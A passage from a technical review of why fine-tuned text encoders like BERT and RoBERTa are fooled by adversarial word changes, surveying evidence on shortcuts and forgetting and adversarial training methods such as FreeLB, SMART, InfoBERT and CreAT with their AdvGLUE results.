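AdvGLUE's results give no sign that a small training set makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial text, which we would expect if memorisation were the main cause. RTE has far fewer training examples than MNLI, yet the leaderboard's best model kept about 72% of its above-chance accuracy on RTE and only 52% on the matched half of MNLI. DeBERTa and ALBERT also scored more than 20 points higher on AdvGLUE's RTE texts than on its MNLI texts. The comparison is rough, since the MNLI texts include ANLI's difficult human-written pairs.

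Repeated training on a small dataset does little harm to clean accuracy either. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) got its best results on RTE by training for more than the usual three epochs with an optimiser correction that BERT's original training code left out. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also found that longer training mostly improved accuracy and stability on small datasets. Both results make it less likely that a few extra epochs do serious damage, though neither concerns attacks.

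Better performance on new ordinary text doesn't reliably bring robustness. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) trained classifiers on ten examples per class, with and without automatically transformed copies of the data. Adding the copies raised the sentiment models' accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 5% but didn't make them more robust to three attacks. The correlation between their accuracy and robustness was −0.28. Topic classifiers did become more robust, so the effect depends on the task.

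The amount of data also seems to matter less than other factors. Across image models, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times more training data reduced attack success by about 3.2% on average, compared with 13.4% for a model ten times larger. For encoders, *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data and Adversarial Robustness* (Dang, Le and Le, 2024) used 13 properties of the fine-tuning data to predict how robust a model would be. Models were more robust when the embeddings of their training texts were closer together. This is a correlation, and a dataset's embeddings can be close together for many reasons.

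Flooding-X, a training method that keeps the training loss from falling too low, provides a more direct test of the memorisation claim.

### Shortcuts

Unlike a quirk memorised from the training set, a shortcut also works on held-out text from the same source. In MNLI, for example, a premise that contains all the hypothesis's words usually entails it. More data from the same source would not remove such a pattern, and accuracy on clean test data would not reveal that a model relies on it.

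Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested whether RoBERTa uses linguistic or surface features when both fit its training data equally well. They paired four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 tasks. In one task, the linguistic feature is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". Every training sentence has both features or neither:

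- "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" has both, so its label is 1.
- "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" has neither, so its label is 0.

A model can learn either rule and get every training sentence right. On the test sentences, the two rules give different answers. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has a main verb in "-ing" but no "the". An answer of 1 means the model used the verb, and an answer of 0 means it used whether "the" was present. The test sentences also come from different templates, so recognising a familiar sentence pattern isn't enough.

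Warstadt and colleagues summarised the answers in a linguistic bias score, which is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic feature:

LBS = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the sentences that the model labels 1 and 0 in agreement with the linguistic rule, while FP and FN count those it labels 1 and 0 against that rule. The score is 1 if the model always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule. If a test has 50 sentences of each label and the model follows the linguistic rule on 40 of each, the score is (1,600 − 100) / 2,500, or 0.6.

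The comparison makes sense only if the model can detect both features, so Warstadt and colleagues first fine-tuned on unambiguous versions of the tasks and excluded models that failed. They pre-trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three on each of four amounts of text, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pre-trained on about 30 billion words. They also repeated each test after replacing 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples, which fit only the linguistic rule.

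| Words in pre-training | Counterexamples needed before the linguistic rule starts to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | None for some tasks |

Most models could detect both linguistic and surface features after relatively little pre-training, but they needed far more before they favoured the linguistic ones. Even RoBERTa-base often followed the surface rule when it saw no counterexamples. Among surface features, models readily used title case but mostly ignored sentence length.

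In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found a similar dependence on counterexamples in real training data. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" contains every word of "The manager saw the tourists" but doesn't entail it. Only 727 of MNLI's training pairs are counterexamples of this kind. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the most shared words, most pre-trained models fell close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random pairs had little effect.

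They also fine-tuned BERT-base for 20 epochs. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI text levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, reaching 62.5%, compared with 53.8% in an earlier study that fine-tuned for less time. Held-out loss rose during the extra epochs while held-out accuracy stayed almost the same. So the usual sign of overfitting appeared while the model was relying less on a shortcut, which is the opposite of what the memorisation claim predicts.

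Reliance on shared words accounts well for errors on some of AdvGLUE's distraction texts, such as those that add "and true is true". Shortcuts explain errors on synonym swaps less completely. HANS tests one known shortcut with fixed texts, whereas TextFooler searches for any wording that changes the model's prediction. A model that handles shared words correctly may still respond differently to "clumsy" and "graceless".

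### Forgetting what pre-training taught

Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), in *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, tested BERT-base's grasp of grammar before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one model normally and another adversarially on each of four tasks: classifying film reviews, news topics, sentences as subjective or objective (SUBJ), and encyclopedia entries (DBpedia). Adversarial fine-tuning shifts the word embeddings in 20 small steps that raise the loss, then updates the model using the shifted embeddings.

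Two of the tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. With that word masked, the model should score the correct option higher. In "A teacher wasn't … by Julie", for example, "insulted" should score higher than "died". A third test trains a simple linear classifier on the last layer's vectors to predict which word each word depends on. Each cell in the table gives accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, then after adversarial fine-tuning.

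| Fine-tuned on | Pronoun agreement | Subject-verb agreement | Word dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original BERT) | 95.3% | 91.0% | 79.3% |
| Film reviews | 69.5% / 90.0% | 78.2% / 88.3% | 66.6% / 74.2% |
| News topics | 65.0% / 90.7% | 90.6% / 91.7% | 69.7% / 74.0% |
| SUBJ | 73.7% / 89.4% | 90.7% / 90.1% | 72.7% / 74.8% |
| DBpedia | 95.1% / 93.5% | 88.7% / 89.4% | 74.9% / 76.4% |

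Ordinary fine-tuning caused large losses on some tests and almost none on others, and adversarial fine-tuning usually reduced the loss. The pronoun results probably overstate the benefit of adversarial fine-tuning. Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the size of the embedding shifts using the same collection of grammar tests, and they trained only one model per setting. The pronoun test also uses BERT's original word-prediction layer to decode the model's vectors, so a lower score may mean that fine-tuning moved the vectors to where this layer can't decode them, even if they still contain the information. The dependency test avoids that problem by training a new classifier, and the gains from adversarial fine-tuning there are smaller but consistent.

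Fine-tuning also made the models depend more on a few words. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how much each word's embedding affected the vectors at the other positions. In three film reviews they show, a single word, such as "stunning", dominated all the others in the ordinary model, while the adversarially trained model had a more layered structure. The ordinary model also relied less on word order. Shuffling the words of SUBJ sentences lowered its accuracy from 96.8% to 81.2%, while the adversarially trained model's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 72.6%.

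This could help explain why changing a few important words, as TextFooler does, causes far more damage than random changes. But Ebrahimi and colleagues compared how well models handled grammar, not how accurate they were under text attacks, so adversarial fine-tuning may preserve grammar and improve robustness through separate effects. RIFT and ROSE, two methods that limit how fine-tuning changes a pre-trained model, offer a more direct test of the link.

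Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, found that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers and concluded that it does not make the model catastrophically forget linguistic features. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Ebrahimi and colleagues also found the sharpest losses in the last two layers. For film reviews, the adversarial model's advantage on word dependencies was 7.6 points at the last layer and much smaller in the middle layers. The middle layers may keep the grammar, but the classifier receives only the last layer's output.

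A model can forget some of what it learned in pre-training even when its later training stays close to the pre-training task. In *BERTnesia* (2021), two models trained further on masked-word prediction became better than the original BERT at that task but generally did worse on tests of factual knowledge. A single measure of forgetting can therefore miss other kinds of loss.

### Fine-tuning more than once

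If forgetting makes models easier to fool, an extra round of fine-tuning should make the problem worse. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, compared models fine-tuned on 600 examples of a target task with models that first trained on 12,000 examples of a related task. The tasks were detecting hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They attacked the models with TextFooler and A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to swap.

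For BERT-base on gender bias, the extra training raised clean accuracy from 76.8% to 77.8% and attack success from 43.6% to 55.8%. Attack success rose in 92% of BERT-base's training sequences, all of RoBERTa-base's and 67% of RoBERTa-large's. More labelled data often made the encoders easier to fool. This fits the forgetting claim, but the models could also have kept shortcuts learned in the earlier task, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

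Another of their results fits less well, because BERT lost part of what it had learned about a task without becoming more vulnerable to attack on it. They trained BERT on the hate speech task, then on the other two tasks, and tested it on hate speech again. Clean accuracy had fallen from 78.1% to 69.9%, but accuracy under A2T had risen slightly, from 54.3% to 55.0%.

Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, studied ten pairs of public classifiers from Hugging Face. In each pair, one model was a further fine-tuned version of the other. Attack success averaged 16.8 points higher for the later model in the eight pairs with BERT's architecture, but it was lower for the later model in both ELECTRA pairs. Qin and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA's training to detect replaced words may help, but two pairs are too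 few to show this. They also attacked every model with texts from the same four datasets, although the pairs include models for financial news and Japanese reviews. Some of the rise may only mean that the later models were less suited to those texts.

### Features that predict well but break under attack

A model can be easy to fool without having overfitted or forgotten anything. Suppose an input has 10,000 features and its label y is either 1 or −1. Each feature equals 0.0233y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one feature matches the label only 50.9% of the time, but the sign of the average of all the features matches it 99% of the time. Now suppose an attacker shifts every feature by 0.0466 against the correct label, which is less than a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. The sign of the average then matches the label only 1% of the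 time. More training data would not help, because averaging is already the most accurate rule for unaltered inputs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real image classifiers are vulnerable in this way. They define a feature f as a number that can be calculated from the input, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change δ:

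useful: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

E stands for the average over all inputs. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. Ordinary training does not discourage the model from using such a feature, because using it lowers the loss.

To check whether these features generalise, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set out of adversarial images:

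1. They took an image, such as a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They made a tiny change that caused an ordinary classifier to answer "cat".
3. They labelled the changed image "cat", although people would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new model on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new model got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, compared with 95.3% for a model trained on the original data. Visible information might have leaked into the random labels, so the researchers also used a fixed rule that labeled every dog, for example, as a "cat". A model that learned from the visible content would then misclassify ordinary test images, but the model trained this way still got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have exploited more than accidents in the original training set, because a model learned from them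 to classify new images.

This is strong evidence that images can have useful features that break under attack, but it doesn't show that all adversarial examples exploit them. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that can't be used to train a new model to classify ordinary ones.

Words can play a similar role in text. The word "clumsy" helps a model classify reviews because people do use it in negative ones, but an attacker can replace it with a synonym. The equivalent experiment would be to train a new encoder on altered reviews labelled with the attacked model's wrong predictions, then test it on ordinary reviews. Researchers would need to check the altered reviews, because some attacks change the meaning and make the "wrong" label correct. Attacks that transfer between encoders are weaker evidence, since two models fine-tuned on the same dataset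 could both learn its chance patterns as well as its useful features.

Fine-tuned image models also show the pattern this explanation predicts. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) repeatedly attacked an image model while fine-tuning it on Caltech-256, a set of object photographs. The model's clean test accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Its accuracy under attack rose to about 25% by update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. This resembles ordinary overfitting, except that robustness began to fall while accuracy on new images was still improving, so stopping when clean accuracy peaked would have missed the most robust version.

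Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that the model first benefits from robust features and later adds non-robust ones. They support this with a calculation similar to the 10,000-feature example, from which they conclude that updating more parameters lets a model rely on weaker features. But the calculation treats each updated weight as a new, independent feature. Doubling every weight in their linear classifier would update all of them without changing any of its answers, so their experiment is better support than the calculation. However, the experiment concerns tiny changes to pixels, and Tu and colleagues saw the opposite trend on HANS, where more epochs helped.

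### Words missing from the fine-tuning data

Synonyms and typos could also fool encoders because the fine-tuning data rarely includes them. If a word piece never appears in the training texts, its embedding receives no gradient from the task, even though fine-tuning changes the layers that process it. A model may then learn how "fantastic" affects a review's label without learning the same for "marvelous".

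Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, use this pair to illustrate how a model can treat a word and its synonym as unequally important. Their method, FLAT, learns an importance score φ for each word. It trains on original and altered texts and adds the penalty |φ(w) − φ(w′)| whenever an altered text replaces w with w′. FLAT made BERT and DeBERTa more robust, including to attacks not used in training. The result suggests that unequal importance scores contribute to the weakness, but it doesn't show that the replacement words were missing from the original training data.

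Words missing from the fine-tuning data can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa on the same GLUE data, so the same words were missing for both, yet DeBERTa got more than twice as many of AdvGLUE's typo texts right. The difference must come from the models, their pre-training or their fine-tuning settings. BERT did even worse on distractions than on typos, although many distractions add only common words. A better test would compare replacement words that appear in the fine-tuning data with ones that don't, matched for how close they are in meaning to the original.

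### Weaknesses that come before fine-tuning

Some of the weakness may already be present when fine-tuning begins. Warstadt and colleagues gave all their models the same ambiguous tasks, and the models with less pre-training relied more on surface features. Pre-training therefore affects which patterns a model learns from its fine-tuning data.

GPT-4 also lost accuracy on AdvGLUE, so models can be vulnerable without any fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuned encoders lost more, but most of the test texts were chosen to fool encoders, so the gap doesn't measure how much fine-tuning adds to the vulnerability.

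Vulnerabilities can also persist through further training. Qin and colleagues compared pairs of earlier and later models, and attacks fooled the later model on 58.2% of texts overall, but on 78.6% of the texts where an attack had fooled the earlier model. (The paper's introduction gives 71.3% instead of 78.6%.) The earlier models were already classifiers, so the weakness could have come from their fine-tuning as well as from pre-training.

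One way to separate these sources is to freeze the pre-trained network and train only a new classifier on top. If damage from fine-tuning were the main cause, this should give the best combination of accuracy and robustness. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tested this with image models. They found that, on harder tasks, small changes in and around the attention layers gave a better combination than training only the classifier or updating the whole network.

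## Adversarial training on word embeddings

Small changes to a text can sharply raise an encoder's loss. Adversarial training tries to fix this by training the encoder on the most harmful changes. Searching for altered sentences takes many queries per training example, and some of the altered sentences no longer fit the original label. Most adversarial training for encoders therefore changes the embeddings instead, because a single gradient gives the direction to move every word's embedding at once.

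### The min-max objective

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss on the training texts. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that a small shift can cause:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

Here X is the list of embeddings for a text's word pieces, δ is a shift with one vector for each piece, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, y is the correct label, and E is the average over training examples. The size of the shift, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It can be at most ε, so the shifted embeddings stay within a ball of radius ε around the originals.

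No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs uphill here. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe the procedure for encoders:

1. Start with a small random shift δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move a fixed distance α uphill, to δ + αg/‖g‖.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, project it back by shrinking it to length ε.
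5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K moves.
6. Update the model's parameters to lower the loss on the shifted embeddings.

Dividing by ‖g‖ makes every move the same length. Without this division, a text that the model already classifies confidently would hardly move, because its gradient is close to zero.

### One step with numbers

For example, a text might have one word, "tedious", whose embedding is (0.4, 0.5). A simple model computes a score s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ from an embedding (x₁, x₂) and gives "negative" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score for this text is 3.2, so the probability is 0.961 and the loss is 0.040. In this example, the limit ε is 0.4 and the step length α is 0.5.

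- The random starting shift is (0.3, −0.1), which has a length of 0.32 and is inside the ball. It moves the embedding to (0.7, 0.4), where the loss happens to be lower, at 0.024.
- The gradient of the loss there is (−0.072, −0.097). Dividing it by its length gives (−0.6, −0.8), and multiplying by α gives a move of (−0.3, −0.4).
- The shift is now (0, −0.5). Its length of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so projection shrinks it to (0, −0.4).
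- The shifted embedding is (0.4, 0.1). The score falls to 1.6, the probability of "negative" to 0.832, and the loss rises to 0.184.

A second step would raise the loss to 0.245, close to the maximum in the ball, 0.263. If training takes only one step before updating the weights, it uses the embedding (0.4, 0.1) to update them from 3 and 4. With an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, they become 3.067 and 4.017, and the loss at the shifted point falls from 0.184 to 0.179. The gradient for the weights is nearly three times as large at the shifted point as at the original embedding, so the model can still learn from an example it had almost fit.

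### Why the shifted vector matches no word

Shifting a word's embedding along the gradient is unlikely to land exactly on one of BERT's 30,000 embeddings, so the result usually corresponds to no word. In the example, no word has the embedding (0.4, 0.1), so no typed text could produce it.

People can't read a shifted embedding, so they can't check whether the label still holds. Zhu and colleagues assume that it does if the shift is small. They also argue that shifting embeddings is strictly stronger than changing text, because it allows changes that are impossible in text. That is true only if the ball of allowed shifts around a word's embedding also contains the replacement words. If "wearisome" lies outside the ball around "tedious", training never tests the model on that swap, however many steps it takes.

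A synonym swap moves one word's embedding a long way and leaves the rest unchanged, while PGD can move every word's embedding a little. If a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.4 is spread evenly over 16 words, each word moves by only 0.1. Experiments are needed to show whether protection against many small shifts also protects against a few large ones.

### FreeLB: using every inner step

PGD computes a gradient at each inner step but updates the parameters only with the final shifted input. The pass through the network that yields the gradient for δ can also yield the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps these gradients and averages them:

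g = (1/K) Σ_{t=0}^{K−1} ∇_θ L(f_θ(X + δ_t), y)

It then updates the parameters once. With K = 3, the model learns from the random shift, the shift after one step and the shift after two. This is like training on a batch three times as large, with both mildly and strongly shifted copies of each text.

An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every inner step, so each shift was computed for a slightly outdated model. FreeLB avoids this by updating them only after all K steps. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so each inner step would otherwise increase the loss of a different network. FreeLB therefore switches off the same parts for all K steps. On RTE, this raised RoBERTa-large's median accuracy over five runs from 87.1% to 88.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.6%.

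Zhu and colleagues were mainly interested in performance on ordinary text, where FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. By contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and they cite losses of as much as 10% and 15% on two standard datasets.

"FreeLB: Enhanced Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding" measured robustness only to changes in word embeddings. It used 2,000 PGD steps per example to search for the largest rise in loss near examples that all the models classified correctly. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.00047 after PGD training and 0.00030 after FreeLB. These rises are far too small to change an answer, so they don't show how FreeLB models perform on altered text.

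### SMART: a smoothness penalty and a limit on each update

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) claim in *SMART* that aggressive fine-tuning on little data makes a model overfit. Their method adds two terms to the usual loss.

The first is a smoothness penalty. Instead of asking how far a shift can raise the loss, SMART asks how far it can move the model's probabilities from their values on the original text. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after the shift, the distance between them is

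ℓ(P, Q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k) + Σ_k q_k log(q_k/p_k)

The distance is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a shift changes them from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.80 and 0.20, the distance is 0.23. The penalty is the largest distance within the ball, averaged over the training texts and multiplied by 1, 3 or 5. It doesn't use the correct label, so a model can reduce it only by giving similar answers to nearby inputs.

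The second term limits how quickly the model's predictions on the training texts change, without directly restricting how far the parameters move. It uses the same distance to penalise differences between the predictions of the new parameters and those of a running average of earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues expect this to preserve knowledge from pre-training, which is also the aim of a later method called RIFT.

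SMART's ball allows each number in an embedding to change by at most 0.00001. The uphill step is up to 100 times as long, so projection cuts most of the changes back to that limit. In effect, the penalty measures how steeply the probabilities change right next to the training text, which gives little information about a synonym some distance away.

On clean text, SMART helped most when training data was scarce, as expected from its motivation. It raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2, which has 27 times as many training examples.

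### InfoBERT: two mutual-information terms

The mutual information I(A; B) of two variables measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, fine-tune a model to maximise

I(Y; T) − nβ Σ_i I(X_i; T_i) + α Σ_j I(T_{k_j}; Z)

X_i is the i-th of n words, T_i is its vector after the embedding layer, Y is the label, and Z, which the classifier uses, is the final vector at the opening marker. The constants α and β set the balance.

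Raising the first part means minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second part, the information bottleneck, reduces the information each word's vector keeps about exactly which word it was. If "tedious" and "wearisome" became harder to tell apart, swapping them would matter less. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between performance on ordinary and adversarial text, and the bound shrinks as this information shrinks. But the bound also includes a constant that remains even when the information is zero, so it supports reducing this information but doesn't guarantee a small gap.

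The third part raises the mutual information between the sentence vector Z and a selected group of words, called anchored features. To select them, InfoBERT ranks the words by the length of the loss gradient at each embedding. It excludes the highest-ranking words as easy to attack and the lowest-ranking ones, such as "the", as uninformative. It keeps those in between, for example from the 50th to the 80th percentile.

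This selection can exclude the most informative words. In a short review such as "A tedious film with a clumsy script", the gradients would probably be largest at "tedious" and "clumsy", the two words that reveal the reviewer's opinion. The anchors would then be "script" and "film", neither of which indicates the label. Longer texts may have more useful words in the middle of the ranking, but the method does not guarantee this.

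### ALUM and CreAT: adversarial pre-training

The methods so far work during fine-tuning, so each new task needs its own adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) presents ALUM, which can also be used during pre-training. ALUM adds a smoothness penalty like SMART's to the masked-word task but drops SMART's limit on updates.

Comparing the model's answer with its own earlier one suits this task better than requiring the original word. In "my dog is [MASK]", the recorded answer is "hairy", but "friendly" would be equally good English. Liu and colleagues weight the penalty ten times as heavily in pre-training as in fine-tuning. To save time, they pre-trained BERT-base normally for 500,000 steps and adversarially for another 500,000.

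Liu and colleagues compared ALUM with a BERT-base that had ordinary pre-training for roughly the same computing time, which allowed 1.6 million steps. On ANLI's test pairs, the standard BERT-base scored 47.4%, the longer-trained one 47.8% and ALUM 50.1%. On the harder version of AdvSQuAD, the F1 scores were 54.0, 56.2 and 60.4, in the same order. Longer training therefore accounts for less than half of ALUM's gain on each test. But both test sets are fixed, and the paper includes neither AdvGLUE scores nor results from live attacks.

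CreAT, from *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, changes what the shift is meant to achieve. Its developers found that on some tasks the usual shifts fooled the classifier while barely changing the encoder's output. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, ordinary adversarial training even lowered BERT-base's accuracy by 3.4 points. CreAT therefore looks for a shift that also pushes the encoder's output vectors away from their original direction:

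δ* = argmax_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} D[q(y|x), p(y|x + δ)] − τ S[h(x), h(x + δ)]

In this formula, x stands for the embeddings, D measures how far the model's probabilities p are from the correct answer q, h is the encoder's final output, S is cosine similarity, and τ sets the weight of the second term. Suppose one shift gives a D of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.98, while another gives 0.25 and 0.80. With τ = 0, which is ordinary adversarial training, the first shift is chosen. With τ = 1, the totals are −0.68 and −0.55, so the second is chosen. The model then trains on the original and shifted embeddings with equal weight.

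The ablation results support using both terms. On MNLI, BERT-base scored 84.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 84.1% with random shifts, 85.2% with ordinary adversarial shifts and 85.3% with CreAT. A shift that only pushed the output vectors apart gave 83.5%. So the direction of the shift matters on this task, although the CreAT paper cites other studies that got similar gains from random noise.

### Scores on AdvGLUE

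Wang and colleagues tested SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT when they built AdvGLUE. The MNLI and QQP columns each average two results, as in the AdvGLUE score.

| Model and training | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | RTE | AdvGLUE | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, ordinary | 33.03 | 27.89 | 27.24 | 39.77 | 40.46 | 33.68 | 85.76 |
| BERT-large, SMART | 25.21 | 25.11 | 28.37 | 34.61 | 38.16 | 30.29 | 85.70 |
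| RoBERTa-large, ordinary | 58.52 | 45.20 | 49.46 | 52.48 | 45.39 | 50.21 | 91.44 |
| RoBERTa-large, SMART | 50.92 | 40.82 | 54.25 | 52.17 | 70.39 | 53.71 | 92.62 |
| RoBERTa-large, FreeLB | 61.69 | 29.60 | 36.63 | 62.29 | 62.17 | 50.47 | 92.28 |
| RoBERTa-large, InfoBERT | 47.61 | 45.83 | 42.42 | 54.86 | 39.47 | 46.04 | 89.06 |

SMART has the best result, adding 3.5 points to RoBERTa's score, but the whole gain comes from RTE, the smallest test set. On the other four tasks, RoBERTa averages 51.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.5 with SMART. SMART also lowers BERT's score by 3.4 points.

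FreeLB's overall gain is tiny, but its scores on individual tasks change a lot. It gains 17 points on RTE and 10 on QNLI, and loses 16 on MNLI and 13 on QQP. These changes are too large to be sampling error, but Wang and colleagues report only one score per method, so some of them could come from random variation between training runs or from differences in settings.

InfoBERT's score is probably too low. Its accuracy on ordinary RTE text was 74.0%, against 86.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that training went badly on that task. Wang and colleagues tried several settings because InfoBERT had no published GLUE results to follow. They had little reason to understate its performance, since Boxin Wang is the first author of both the InfoBERT and AdvGLUE papers. Even without RTE, InfoBERT averages 47.7, almost four points below ordinary RoBERTa.

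FreeLB lowered RoBERTa's accuracy against changed words, where training on shifted embeddings should help most. Accuracy on the five word-changing attacks averages 56.0% with ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with FreeLB, 55.4% with InfoBERT and 62.0% with SMART. These averages weight the tasks equally, so SMART's gain may again come largely from RTE. FreeLB's gains are on human-written text, including a rise from 38% to 67% on CheckList's sentences about negation and time. All three methods did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on distractions, where InfoBERT lost ten points. This fits the 2026 finding in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that training against word changes often fails to protect against inserted text.

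Even a real gain of a few points on AdvGLUE would be modest evidence of robustness, because a model can also score higher just by making different mistakes from the surrogate models.

### CreAT's gains and the two averages

CreAT's developers pre-trained BERT-base for another 100,000 steps, then fine-tuned it normally and tested it on AdvGLUE's development set. The original BERT-base averaged 35.4 over five runs. Extra ordinary pre-training raised this to 36.4, FreeLB fine-tuning to 37.6 and CreAT pre-training to 39.1. CreAT's advantage over ordinary pre-training was 8.4 points on the matched half of MNLI and between −0.7 and 3.3 points everywhere else. (The paper's text gives a 6.2-point gain on QQP, but its table gives 3.0.)

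This comparison is useful because it separates the effect of CreAT from that of training longer, but it matches the number of steps, not the computing time. Finding each shift took two extra forward and backward passes through the network, so ordinary training could have run far more steps in the same time. ALUM's comparison is fairer in this respect. Repeating the training five times also doesn't reduce the sampling error from the small development set.

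For DeBERTa-large, CreAT's paper reports a rise from 59.1 to 61.1 on the test set, while the official leaderboard shows 60.86 and 62.49. The results are the same, but the averages are different. The paper takes a plain mean of seven numbers: one each for SST-2, QNLI and RTE, two for the halves of MNLI, and accuracy and F1 for QQP. The leaderboard averages the five task results, so MNLI and QQP each count only once:

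| | SST-2 | QQP | QNLI | MNLI | RTE | Mean of seven | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 57.9 | 60.4 and 48.0 | 57.9 | 58.4 and 52.5 | 78.9 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| With CreAT | 63.5 | 67.5 and 54.5 | 61.8 | 56.7 and 51.7 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |

Scores are higher on the leaderboard than in the paper because RTE, the task with the highest accuracy, counts for a fifth of the leaderboard's average but only a seventh of the paper's. CreAT also did the most harm on RTE, lowering accuracy by 6.9 points, so its average gain is 1.6 points on the leaderboard, down from 2.0 in the paper. CreAT still improved three of the five tasks by about four points or more. But it was not compared with a DeBERTa given the same number of steps of ordinary pre-training, so some of that improvement may have nothing to do with adversarial shifts.

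### Larger gains under live attack

The results look much better under live attack. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT in eleven existing ways and attacked each version on 1,000 texts from AG News and 1,000 from IMDB. To keep the altered texts reasonable, they limited the number of queries and the share of words changed, to 30% in a news item and 10% in a film review. They then developed FreeLB++, which removes the projection back into the ball and takes many more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB).

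| Training | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
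| Real altered sentences | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |

FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB, and FreeLB++ raised it by more than 30 on both, without any loss of clean accuracy. Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the size of the ball. With PGD on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% for a limit of 0.01, 43.6% for 0.1 and 45.2% for 1, at which point the limit no longer had any effect. This supports the suspicion that small balls exclude most of the changes that a word swap makes.

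More steps help only up to a point. Without projection, K steps of length α can move the embeddings by up to roughly Kα, so taking more steps also searches a larger region. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps and FreeLB++'s accuracy under attack at 30, after which both declined. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that the shifted inputs eventually become too unlike real text to be useful. (Training for more epochs has a separate risk, robust overfitting.)

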